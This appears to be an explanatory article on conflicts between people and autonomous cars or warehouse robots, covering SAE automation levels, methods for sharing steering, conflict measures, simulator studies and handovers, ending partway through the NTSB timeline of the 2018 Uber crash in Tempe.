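# Conflicts between people and machines in autonomous cars and warehouse robots

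## What counts as a conflict between a person and an autonomous machine?

A person and an autonomous machine are in conflict when they cannot both safely reach their goals or carry out their actions. A driver may steer left to go round a cyclist while the car's lane-keeping system steers right, or a warehouse worker may kneel in an aisle on a robot's route. Two machines can also conflict, for example when two robots head for the same gap between shelves. A machine's "goal" here means the result its software is designed to produce, such as keeping the car between two painted lines, and does not imply wishes or awareness.

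Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October, Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cited a report by the news site Semafor that the fleet had roughly 4,000 cars. Far more cars have systems that assist a driver, who must keep watching the road. The conflicts inside such a car differ from those around a driverless one, so it helps to establish first who is driving.

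### Who is driving: the SAE levels

The usual measure of driving automation is a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE first issued the scale in 2014 and last revised it in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels divide up the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

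| Level | SAE's name | What the system does while it is on | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Nothing sustained; it may warn or step in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives, and supervises the system |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives: watches the road, ready to take over without notice |
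| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving, within set conditions | May look away, but must respond to a request to take over |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving within set conditions, and stops safely by itself | Rides as a passenger, or is absent |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The same, wherever a human driver could manage | Rides as a passenger, or is absent |

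The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the scale, called it a "very bright line" in SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). At Level 2 and below, the person is driving, even with their hands off the wheel. General Motors' Super Cruise steers hands-free, but Wendling places it at Level 2 because the driver must keep watching the road and a camera checks the driver's face to enforce this. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to the scale, gives lay readers much the same test, which is that if you have to pay attention, you are still driving.

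From Level 3 up, the car does the whole driving task, but Level 3 still requires a person who is ready to take over. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the joint edition of the standard by ISO and SAE International (2021), gives the details. When a Level 3 car meets something beyond its limits, such as a crash scene on the motorway, it issues a takeover request (the standard's term is "request to intervene") and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then resumes driving or stops the car. A Level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state, without that person's help, for instance by switching on its hazard lights, pulling on to the shoulder and parking. Some Level 3 cars can do this when the shoulder is free, but they don't count as Level 4 because their makers cannot guarantee it, for example on a bridge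 with no shoulder. "Driverless" describes a car that runs with nobody on board who has a duty to drive or to stand by.

Remote help complicates this a little. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates the car, while in remote assistance that person only sends information or advice and the car keeps driving itself. Wendling classifies a driverless car that depends on remote driving as Level 3 and one that depends on remote assistance as Level 4.

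heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported that the German carmakers BMW and Mercedes had dropped Level 3 automation from the renewed versions of their flagship saloons, citing weak demand. BMW had charged 6,000 euros for an option that let drivers turn to other activities on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and Mercedes had offered a similar one that eventually worked at up to 95 km/h. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) gave two further reasons: the cost of the technology and the few situations in which a driver could use it. BMW is now focusing on what the industry calls "Level 2+", a label that Wendling rejects ("There are no in-betweens!"). Volkswagen, by contrast, has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, and aims for deliveries in 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

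The scale is a poor guide to how much conflict to expect. It assigns roles according to a system's design, not people's behaviour, so a driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. It also leaves out automatic emergency braking and some lane keeping assistance because they intervene only briefly. A Level 0 car can therefore turn the steering wheel against its driver's hands, while a Level 4 taxi may not have a steering wheel at all.

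### The main warehouse machines

SAE's levels apply only to road vehicles. In warehouses, it is more useful to classify machines by how they move, because that determines where people encounter them.

An automated guided vehicle (AGV) follows a fixed route without a driver, guided by magnetic tape on the floor, a buried wire or reflectors on the walls. If a pallet blocks the route, a typical AGV stops and waits until somebody moves the pallet. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) carries a map and sensors, usually laser scanners, and plans its own way around the pallet. This makes it more useful in a busy aisle but harder to predict than an AGV, whose route workers can learn. An AMR may pass on the left one day and on the right the next.

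In a typical storage-grid system, goods sit in stacked bins under a lattice of rails, and small wheeled robots run along the top, lift bins out and bring them to a workstation. People meet these robots mainly at the workstation, or when a technician goes onto the grid to free a stuck robot. Picking arms are robotic arms, generally bolted in place, that lift single items out of bins with a gripper or suction cup. Any conflict with a worker is therefore over the space within the arm's reach, which many sites close off with a fence or light curtain.

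### Sharing, trading and supervising control

Engineers distinguish three ways of dividing control between a person and a machine. In shared control, both act on the same vehicle or robot at the same time, as when a driver and a car both turn the steering wheel. In traded control, they take turns doing the task. In supervisory control, the machine acts by itself while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed.

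The vocabulary is older than self-driving cars. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A topology of shared control systems*, trace supervisory control to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan on operating a robot at a distance, and the contrast between sharing and trading control to later work by Sheridan and Verplank on undersea robots. They also report that researchers have never agreed on what shared control includes. They define it narrowly, requiring the person and robot to both sense and act together on a task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. A buzzer that sounds when the car drifts out of its lane does not qualify, because it informs the driver but does not act. Stability control does not qualify either when it makes corrections too fast for any human to make.

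Real machines mix these arrangements. A Level 2 car may share steering with its driver and trade control of the speed, handing it back when the driver brakes. The driver supervises throughout. A warehouse controller who watches forty AMRs on a screen is a supervisor, but becomes something closer to a driver when using a joystick to steer one of them out of a corner.

Authority is the right, built into the design, to decide what the vehicle or robot does. An override is an input from one party that cancels or replaces the other's action. For example, a driver can override cruise control by braking, and a car can override its driver by braking while the driver's foot is on the accelerator. Arbitration is the rule or algorithm that resolves differing commands, either by picking one or by blending them. People disagree about whether a car should ever have final authority over its driver.

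Research on these conflicts began largely in aviation, where pilots have long traded control with autopilots. Abbink and colleagues judge that problems researchers identified there decades ago still persist, including misplaced trust, trouble switching authority and loss of skills.

### Five places where a conflict can start

Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink (2016), in *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine*, proposed sorting conflicts by where they begin. They took the idea from hierarchical task analysis, a method that breaks a job into goals and the steps that serve them, and named five possible sources of conflict: intent, information gathering, information processing, decision-making and action implementation. These roughly follow the order of a deliberate act, in which an agent has an aim, takes in the situation, interprets it, chooses what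 to do and does it. Two agents can differ at any of these stages.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. A car is travelling on the right of a two-lane road with its lane-keeping system on, and a cyclist is riding ahead near the right edge. The driver steers left towards the centre line, and the system pushes the steering wheel back to the right.

Perhaps the two differ in intent. The driver wants to leave the cyclist a metre and a half of room, while the system steers to keep the car between the lines. Perfect sensors would not resolve this conflict, because the two would still steer toward different positions on the road.

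A driver and a car can also conflict when they have the same aim but different information. The driver may have seen a cyclist whom the system has not detected because low sun has dazzled its camera. In other cases, the system has information that the driver lacks. Its rear-corner radar may have picked up a motorcycle overtaking on the left that the driver missed in the mirror, so the driver needs the system's steering push to the right.

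Suppose next that the driver and the software have both detected the cyclist. The driver sees the cyclist glance back and concludes that the cyclist is about to swing out around a drain cover. The software projects a straight path from the last second of movement and calculates that the current gap is wide enough. This is a conflict of information processing, because the driver and the software make different forecasts from the same facts.

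The driver and the software may choose different actions even when they make the same prediction. For example, both predict that the cyclist will swerve, but the driver chooses to pass wide at once while the software chooses to brake and wait behind. Either plan would keep the cyclist safe, but carrying out part of each might not.

Finally, a conflict can occur in the action itself. For example, the driver and the system both steer left, but the system turns the wheel sooner and harder than the driver expects. The driver grips the wheel and holds it back, so the car moves out late.

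In nearly every version, the driver feels the steering wheel push against their hands and has about a second to guess why. But the remedies have little in common. A better camera solves the problem of dazzle but not the mismatch of intent, which requires a way for the driver to signal the manoeuvre to the system, such as letting the indicator suspend lane keeping. Gentler steering helps only with the last version.

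A worker and an autonomous mobile robot (AMR) in a warehouse aisle compete for floor space rather than for control of a steering wheel. Their intents conflict when the worker needs to stand at a shelf to count stock and the robot's task is to get through to the packing station. A conflict in information occurs when the robot's scanner, which sweeps at ankle height, misses a box the worker is holding out into the aisle. In a processing conflict, the software classes the motionless worker as a fixed obstacle and plans a path that leaves no room for the worker to step back. In a decision conflict, each tries to give way but chooses the same side. In an action conflict, both have chosen sides that would work, but the heavily loaded robot's rear end swings wide as it turns.

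Vanderhaegen (2021), in *Heuristic-based method for conflict discovery of shared control*, tried to find such mismatches by reasoning alone, before anybody gets hurt. The method describes driver and system by their competence, their availability and their possibility to act, then looks for situations in which the two would decide differently. Vanderhaegen applied it to lane keeping assistance and automated cruise control, collected 43 drivers' views on the resulting conflicts, and had 17 people analyse them in a tutorial on human error. Many of the conflicts involved confusion between the driver's reasoning and the system's, sometimes with dangerous results. Drivers' opinions can show that a conflict is plausible, but not how often it happens on the road. Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis* that designers can specify only some conflicts in advance,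 and that the most dangerous may come from interactions that nobody modelled.

### Why a design cannot simply minimise conflict

Itoh and colleagues stress that the value of a conflict depends on who is right, so not every conflict is a defect. A conflict is undesirable when the person is right, because it is a nuisance and degrades performance, but desirable when the machine is right, because it warns the person, helps them, or overrules their mistake.

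Suppose a lane-keeping system pushes back against the driver 100 times in a year, and the driver was right 95 of those times. A designer who counts conflicts would conclude that the system is nearly always wrong, while one who counts crashes may care only about the other five times, when the driver had nodded off. Making the system less sensitive would reduce the 95 mistaken interventions, but probably also the five useful ones. Switching it off would end these conflicts but also remove the protection.

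"Nuisance" is also too mild a word for some cases. If the driver is right about the cyclist, the system is steering the car towards a person. The framework's two cases also leave out situations where both parties are wrong or both are right. If a driver swerves left around a fallen branch while the system steers right, each has chosen a safe path, but averaging their steering would send the car into the branch.

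Two years later, Abbink, the third author of the 2016 paper, and colleagues wrote that designers of shared control should minimise conflicts by modelling the robot's actions on human behaviour, and that when a conflict does arise, the person should have the time and ability to influence what the robot does. This differs from the 2016 position, but the two can be reconciled. A car that takes bends the way its driver does will make fewer needless tugs at the wheel, and it will still resist when the driver falls asleep, because that driver doesn't normally drift off the road. Matching human habits removes conflicts over style, but it leaves open what to do when a habit is dangerous or when the machine has detected something the person has not.

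Varga and colleagues measure conflict by comparing the two parties' commands at each instant. Their first measure, opposition, is ½(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the commands. It is 0 when the commands point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite ways. Their second, mismatch of effort, is the difference between the strengths of the two commands divided by their sum. If a driver turns the wheel left with a torque of 3 newton metres and the system turns it right with 1, opposition is 1 and mismatch is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. Both numbers are the same whether the driver is avoiding a cyclist or falling asleep, so they can't be used to decide who should give way.

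The researchers assume that the machine should yield to the person. In their simulation, a person and an automatic controller jointly move a point across a plane towards slightly different targets. The controller shifts its target towards the person's, and does so faster when a conflict index built on the two measures is higher. The targets then converge and the conflict ends, whereas without this rule the person and the controller push against each other indefinitely. Yielding is always right in the simulation because the controller knows the person's target exactly and that target is never a bad one. On a road, neither the driver nor the car can reliably determine at the time which of them is right.

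### Malfunctions, accidents and attacks

A malfunction that stops a machine from acting may be dangerous, but it is not a conflict, because the machine is no longer doing anything that could clash with the person's actions. In one example from the ISO and SAE International standard, a camera fails, the steering feature displays a warning and switches itself off, and the driver must steer unaided. The standard separates such failures from brief lapses caused by the limits of a driver-support feature's design. A system that follows an old lane marking through roadworks, because its software cannot distinguish old paint from new, has not failed in the standard's sense, but it is in conflict with a driver who follows the new marking.

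A conflict caused by a malfunction is a borderline case. Suppose a faulty radar falsely detects an obstacle and the car brakes hard. The driver, who can see an empty road ahead and a lorry close behind, presses the accelerator. Repairing the radar would prevent this particular conflict, but until then the outcome depends on whether the design lets the accelerator override the brake.

Collisions can also happen without any disagreement. A driver and a Level 2 system may both fail to notice a stopped lorry and keep going until the car hits it. The case of a worker with a trolley who meets an AMR at a blind corner is harder to classify. Neither had detected the other, so they did not disagree in the ordinary sense, but their actions were incompatible because both were about to occupy the same space. That is enough to make it a conflict, with its source in information gathering. A mirror or a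 sensor at the corner might have helped, but a rule about who gives way would not have.

Intention also separates safety, which concerns harm that nobody intended, from security, which concerns harm by someone who interferes on purpose. An AMR that stops because its scanner has detected a worker's leg looks the same from the aisle as one that stops because an intruder has sent it a false stop command. The two cases need different engineering because an intruder actively searches for weaknesses.

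Drivers have sometimes acted in ways that are hard to classify as either a conflict or an attack. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, used to check that the driver was attentive by sensing hands and torque on the steering wheel. Wendling told SAE International that people could defeat the check by hanging a counterweight on the wheel, and that some users left the driver's seat. In May 2021 Tesla announced that it would also start monitoring the driver with a cabin camera. A driver who hangs a weight on the wheel deliberately interferes with a safety function, as an attacker would, but presumably only wants to avoid being bothered. In the terms of Itoh and colleagues, this is a conflict of intent in which the machine is right, and the weight ends the conflict without reducing the danger.

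## How do a driver and a car share one steering wheel?

In most cars, a steel shaft joins the steering wheel to the gears that turn the front tyres. A lane-keeping system steers such a car with an electric motor that moves the same parts as the driver. Engineers call this coupled shared control. They also call it haptic (touch-based) shared control, because the driver feels what the motor is doing. In uncoupled shared control, a sensor reads the angle of the steering wheel, software combines that reading with the machine's own command, and motors turn the tyres to match the result. No shaft carries the driver's force to the tyres.

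In a coupled car, the driver can overpower the motor if the designer has made it weak enough. In an uncoupled car, the software has final authority, however firmly the driver turns the wheel. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues drew this distinction in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (2020), which covers more than a hundred studies of shared steering, about 30 of them on uncoupled designs.

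### Forces that meet at the wheel

A coupled steering wheel carries turning forces from the driver's arms, from the motor and from the tyres, which tend to straighten as the car rolls. The driver feels the tyres and, when the motor is on, a push towards the path the software has planned. The driver can relax and follow the push, or stiffen their arms and override it.

When a car approaches a left-hand bend, the software needs a path through it. Most drivers cut a bend slightly, so a motor that holds the car to the middle of the lane will tug at a driver who is doing nothing wrong. The designer must also decide how much the motor should turn the wheel in anticipation of the bend, while the car is still exactly on its path, and how hard it should push once the car has strayed. Another setting is stiffness, which is how strongly the wheel resists when the driver turns it away from the software's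 chosen angle. Marcano and colleagues compare stiffness to a flying instructor's grip on a pupil's controls, because the pupil can tell from a tight grip that the instructor disapproves. Stiffness is useful because designers can adjust it to raise or lower the machine's authority without much changing how the car steers by itself.

In the reviewed studies, haptic guidance helped drivers keep to the path, often with less effort, and reduced collisions with obstacles. But some drivers misread the force on the wheel, fought it or felt overwhelmed by it. Systems with a mathematical model of the driver's behaviour produced fewer of these conflicts. Nearly all the evidence came from driving simulators. Of the coupled systems that had a driver model and were tested with real people, only one had run in an actual car, at 36 km/h.

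### Mixing the commands in software

Software in an uncoupled car can follow an explicit rule for blending the two commands:

u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_machine

Here u is the tyres' steering angle, and a is the driver's share of control, between 0 and 1. Suppose the driver steers 4 degrees left and the machine steers 2 degrees right. If a is 0.5, the tyres turn 1 degree left. If a is 0.8, they turn 2.8 degrees left. If a is 0.2, they turn 0.8 degrees right, even though the driver is steering left.

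In a coupled car, software can change how hard the motor pushes but cannot scale down the force of the driver's arms, so the rule does not literally describe coupled steering. Researchers still use it as a rough description of how much of the total effort the driver and the motor each supply.

Uncoupling removes most of the physical struggle, and drivers spend less effort. The drawback is that the car may turn more or less than the driver intended, which can feel like a loss of control. A second motor therefore has to create artificial feedback at the steering wheel so that the driver can feel what the tyres and the software are doing. Few tests of uncoupled sharing had used real vehicles by 2020. In one that Marcano and colleagues describe, a group at MIT used a remotely driven vehicle and recorded 78% fewer collisions than with manual control, at speeds 26% higher.

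Averaging can also steer the car into an obstacle that both the driver and the machine were trying to avoid, such as the fallen branch. Erlien and colleagues, whose work the review covers, prevented this by treating the gap on each side of an obstacle as a separate corridor. Their software calculates the best path through each corridor and picks one. It then leaves the driver's steering almost unchanged unless that would take the car out of the corridor, in which case it changes the steering only as much as needed to stay inside.

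Some designs add the two commands instead of averaging them. Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, did this for the accelerator and brake, which largely determine whether a car can reach a gap in the next lane. They say this preserves the driver's authority because the driver's input always counts in full. It does so only in a limited sense, since the machine can cancel the driver's braking by adding an equal amount of acceleration. They therefore included a penalty for the machine's effort in the calculation. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 5 reduced the machine's share of the total effort from about 75% to below 43%, but lane changes took longer.

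Wu and colleagues then compared their controller with a Level 2 system in recorded motorway traffic. The shared controller brought the car to a usable gap after 5.90 seconds in one case and 6.26 in another, compared with 7.17 and 9.27 for Level 2. It was worse at damping changes of speed for the car behind, scoring 0.93 and 0.94 on their measure, where lower is better, while Level 2 scored 0.86 and 0.65. The machine also supplied 51% and 60% of the effort, which is a lot for a method meant to intervene as little as possible. In these tests, a model fitted to recorded driving stood in for the human driver.

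### How large should each share be?

The simplest choice is to give the driver and the car fixed shares of the steering, as Fujioka and colleagues did in an early experiment on blended steering in 1999. This is predictable, but with an equal split, a driver who falls asleep still has half the steering.

Many designs divide control according to risk. The software estimates how soon the car will cross a lane marking or hit something, and it raises the machine's share of control as that time shrinks. This assumes that the driver is at fault. Huang, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation*, assumed instead that the machine was at fault. Their software predicts where the machine's commands will put the car half a second later and scores the danger from 0 to 1. As the danger rises, the software lowers the limit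 on the machine's commands. It sets this limit with fuzzy rules, which use graded terms such as "small" and "very big" instead of sharp thresholds.

In one simulation by Huang and colleagues, a fault gradually pushed the machine's steering command about 17 degrees off course. The car stayed in its lane because a simulated driver supplied the missing steering with a lag of 0.2 seconds. They had checked that driver model against five people changing lanes in a simulator. The result shows that the method works if the driver is attentive and quick, but a real driver may be neither when a machine has been doing most of the driving.

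When a car drifts towards the edge of its lane, one design gives the machine more authority over the steering and another gives it less. The software can't divide authority based on risk alone, because it also needs evidence of whether the driver's or the machine's steering is causing the risk.

Some designs divide the steering according to the driver's state. Some of these follow a U-shaped curve that gives the driver the most help when the workload is very low or very high. Others use a formula. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested one in *A Human-Oriented Cooperative Driving Approach* as a comparison for their own method. It sets the machine's share at exp(−(2I)³·A³), where I is the driver's involvement and A is driving ability. They set involvement at 0.6 for a concentrating driver, 0.45 for a normal one and 0.3 for a distracted one. If the car is exactly on its reference path, A is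 1 and the machine's share is 18%, 48% or 81%, respectively.

The formula, however, measures ability by how close the driver is to that path. When a normal driver is one metre to the side of it, A drops to 0.64 and the machine's share rises from 48% to 83%. That helps if the driver is wandering. But if the driver has pulled out to avoid a cyclist whom the sensors missed, the formula scores good driving as poor and gives more control to the machine, which hasn't detected the cyclist.

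Another approach uses game theory to treat the driver and the machine as two players, each choosing the steering that best serves its own aims, given what the other will probably do. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can improve its result by changing only its own steering. In a Stackelberg game, one player leads and the other adapts, and designers often make the driver the leader. Software can use either solution to calculate the steering or each player's share of control. But the calculation requires a formula for the driver's aims, including the path the driver would like to take, and drivers don't have such a formula to provide.

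Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and keeps those that earn the best score. Several times a second, their program receives the two steering angles, a number for the driver's state and measurements of the car's motion, and it outputs the machine's share of the steering. During training, it lost points for leaving the path, jerky movement and conflict, and it lost 200 points for a collision. They trained it with a simulated driver who took 0.2 seconds to react when concentrating, 0.3 normally and 0.5 when distracted.

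The program settled on machine shares of roughly 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for those three states. This is not much of a discovery, because the score penalised any gap between the machine's share and the number for the driver's state. The fixed rule that the researchers used as a second comparison had the same three shares. Learning made the machine's share vary around those values. For example, it fell as the driver began to turn into a bend, then rose to help finish the turn.

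### A conflict index, step by step

Varga and colleagues leave the shares alone, at one half each, and change the machine's goal instead. The two targets for the jointly steered point start 0.6 units apart, and the software repeats the following steps every 0.025 seconds:

1. It calculates each party's push from the point's distance to that party's target and from its speed.
2. It works out opposition (0 if the pushes have the same direction, 1 if they have opposite ones) and mismatch of effort (0 if they are equally strong). It then multiplies opposition by E/(E + 0.01), where E is the sum of the squared strengths, so that direction hardly counts when both pushes are tiny.
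3. It adds these up into a score, s = 1/(E + 0.01) + 4·opposition + 4·mismatch.
4. It converts the score into a conflict index between 0 and 1, c = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).
5. It moves the machine's target towards the person's by a fraction 0.02·c of the remaining distance.
6. It applies the average of the two pushes to the point.

The table shows two cases along a single line, using the paper's settings. In the first, the person pushes with +2 and the machine with −1. In the second, both push with +2.

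| | Opposed: +2 and −1 | Identical: +2 and +2 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 5 | 8 |
| Opposition | 0.996 | 0.001 |
| Mismatch | 0.332 | 0 |
| Score s | 5.51 | 0.13 |
| Conflict index c | 0.996 | 0.53 |
| Gap between targets closed per step | 1.99% | 1.06% |
| Gap closed in one second at that rate | 55% | 35% |

An index of 0.53 is odd for two parties who agree completely. It is that high because no term in the score can be negative and step 4 converts a score of zero to 0.5, so the index as printed can never fall below 0.5. Even with no conflict, the machine gives up at least 1% of the remaining distance at every step, and the worst possible conflict only doubles that rate.

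The first term in the score causes a second problem. As both pushes fade, E approaches zero, the term approaches 100 and the index rises to its maximum of 1. Yet the researchers report that the index falls to zero once the targets have met and the pushes have faded. A minus sign in front of the term would make the index fall, so this may be a misprint in the paper rather than an error in the simulation. Even with the minus sign, the identical pushes in the table would score 0.47, and the machine would still yield.

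If the machine does not yield, the paper's settings bring the point to rest about 0.25 units from the person's target, with each side still pushing in opposite directions at a strength of about 1.8. Yielding ends this opposition, but Varga and colleagues compared it only with not yielding. The targets would also meet if the machine gave up a constant 1% per step without measuring anything, so the results do not show that the conflict index is useful. A formula, not a person, generated the "human" pushes, and trials with people are future work.

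### When the driver's goal is the dangerous one

Suppose the person's target lies in the path of an overtaking motorcycle and the machine's target is clear of it. The two pushes then oppose each other, the index rises towards 1, and the machine's target moves towards the motorcycle at the highest rate the algorithm allows. After a second, the distance between the targets has shrunk by more than half. The algorithm does not check whether either target is safe.

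The same paper gives an example in which a worker who shares control of a factory robot repeatedly steers it into the same object, while the automation's preferred path is free of collisions. The software detects the pattern and shifts weight towards the automation. The paper's algorithm could not do this, because its equations keep the weights fixed and change only the machine's goal.

When a driver signals a lane change, Wang and colleagues' software checks whether the manoeuvre is safe and plans a path to suit the driver only if it is. They staged a case in which a driver at 60 km/h pulled left to overtake a slower car without noticing a hazard in the left lane. The machine's share of control dropped at first, as the software began to follow the driver's intention. It then rose sharply when the software detected the hazard, and the car passed on the right instead. The initial drop shows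 that such a check cannot account for hazards the sensors have not yet detected.

### What happened when people took part

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when the driver and the machine each miss obstacles that the other detects. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at 36 km/h along a road with ten obstacles on its centreline. In each run, the researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and two others from the machine. The participants knew this, but not which obstacles were hidden.

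They drove three runs under each of three arrangements. In haptic shared control, driver and motor steered together throughout. In "autopilot", the machine steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In "active safety", the driver steered until the machine predicted a collision and took over, with a stiffer motor than in the other two arrangements. The table shows how many obstacles they hit.

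| Arrangement | Both could detect it (of 198) | Hidden from the driver (of 66) | Hidden from the machine (of 66) | All (of 330) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic shared control | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 (1.8%) |
| Autopilot | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 (3.0%) |
| Active safety | 3 | 19 | 0 | 22 (6.7%) |

The arrangements did not differ significantly overall, but the 19 hits on obstacles hidden from the driver were significantly more than under either of the other arrangements. Bhardwaj and colleagues observed that participants often would not let go of the wheel when the machine steered around something they could not see. They held their course and hit the obstacle, or reacted so late that they barely missed it. Here the driver's goal was the dangerous one, and a stronger motor did not ensure that the car avoided the obstacle, because a coupled wheel lets the driver resist. The researchers expect that a steer-by-wire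 car, where the tyres can turn independently of the driver's hands, would behave very differently.

Haptic sharing may have done better because drivers had felt the motor steering throughout and were used to following it, whereas in active safety the push was unexpected. However, participants driving alone hit none of the 264 obstacles they could see, while under the three sharing arrangements they hit nine that both the driver and the car could detect. The experiment was small, and 40% of the obstacles were missed by either the driver or the car, so people may respond differently to a fault that occurs once a year.

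Wang and colleagues also tested their learning method with people, in a simulator with a gaming steering wheel. Seven drivers with an average age of 24 tried it alongside the fixed shares and the formula, without knowing which was which. The average conflict score was 2.40 for the learning method, 6.26 for the formula and 7.78 for the fixed shares. Every driver had the lowest conflict score with the learning method. They also trusted it most, at 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.6 for each of the others.

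The conflict score is the average difference between the driver's steering angle and the angle that the tyres receive. Under the blending rule, this equals the machine's share multiplied by the difference between the two commands. A machine can lower its score by planning the same steering as the driver or by taking a smaller share, and a car with no assistance would score zero. This difference was also part of the conflict penalty used to train the learning program. With the learning program, the cars also kept closer to their intended path, which is more persuasive than a low conflict score. Their average error was 9.8, against 11.1 for the formula, 11.4 for the fixed shares and 22.5 for unaided driving. All seven drivers were in a normal state, so this comparison did not test the method on distracted people, who have the most to gain from it.

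An older experiment suggests why estimating the person's aim matters. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022), 13 people remotely guided a simulated robot through a disaster site. They used traded control, in which the operator and the software could each take over from the other. The existing software compared the robot's motion with that of an ideal route planner and switched control when the difference grew large. It therefore treated an operator who turned aside to inspect something as a failing driver. The software took control, the operator took it back, and the cycle repeated.

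The researchers added a webcam that tracked the operator's head to show whether they were facing the screen, and an algorithm that estimated which destination the operator was heading for from the robot's distance and angle to each candidate. If the operator appeared to be exploring, the software left them in control. By the experimenters' count, conflicts fell from 9.9 per run to 4.8, and the operators' own count fell by a similar amount. Collisions fell from 1.23 per run to 0.23, while the time to finish hardly changed. Panagopoulos and colleagues call the drop in collisions statistically significant but print a p-value of 0.23, which would not be significant. Their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.023, so they probably left out a zero.

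### Cars that tolerate the driver's steering

Cars on sale use simpler methods than these. They differ mainly in whether lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, stays on when the driver steers a little. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, uses the term "cooperative steering" for systems that stay on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* places Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist in this group. In the versions studied, General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stopped centring the car when the driver steered.

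If lane centring switches off when the driver steers, the struggle at the wheel ends at once, but drivers who lose the assistance by moving half a metre away from a lorry may learn to keep their hands still. IIHS therefore considers this in its safety ratings. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), lane centring should not switch off when the driver adjusts the steering, because this can discourage physical involvement in driving. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* treats shared control as a general design principle and adds that a car should not change lanes without the driver's input.

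The evidence for this advice comes from an IIHS survey about driving situations that most people would find unnerving. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports that IIHS questioned 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan or Infiniti, and Tesla cars. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to the driver-safety company eDriving. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that "small differences in system design can nudge drivers toward safer habits".

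The survey supports that conclusion only weakly, because it recorded what owners said they would do rather than what they did, and because people who choose a Tesla may differ from people who choose a Nissan in ways unrelated to steering. Hands-free driving is a less likely explanation, because each group contained one system that allowed it and one that did not. Most owners in the survey also believed that their own car had cooperative steering, whether or not it did. A driver who wrongly believes this could nudge the wheel to avoid a pothole, relax again, and not realise that the car had stopped steering.

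## What goes wrong when control passes between car and driver?

With traded control, each handover risks leaving neither the driver nor the car in control. For example, a driver might switch off lane centring by steering around a pothole, then relax without realising that they now have to steer. People have died because a driver did not take over, or took over only part of the driving. In other crashes, the driver took over by accident, or took over on purpose and hit somebody else.

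### Who starts the handover, and who ends up driving

*A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) sorts handovers by whether the car or the driver starts them and which of the two is in control afterwards.

| Who starts it | Who is in control afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | The driver brakes because the car has missed an obstacle |
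| Driver | Car | The driver switches on lane centring and cruise control |
| Car | Driver | The car meets a crash scene it cannot handle and issues a takeover request |
| Car | Car | The car takes over from a driver who is having a heart attack |

Drivers who choose to take control are usually ready for it. The danger is greater when the car hands control to a driver who did not ask for it, and most simulator experiments study this case. The next section discusses whether a car should ever overrule its driver, a question raised by the last row.

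Lu and de Winter also treat steering and speed as separate tasks, so one can pass to the driver while the other stays with the car. SAE's levels don't show this difference, because a car that only steers and a car that only controls speed are both Level 1.

### The driver who does not step in

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an operator in the driver's seat was supervising it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

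| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the SUV's path |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the SUV's path |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
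| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the SUV's path |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Partly in the SUV's lane; planned to steer round her |
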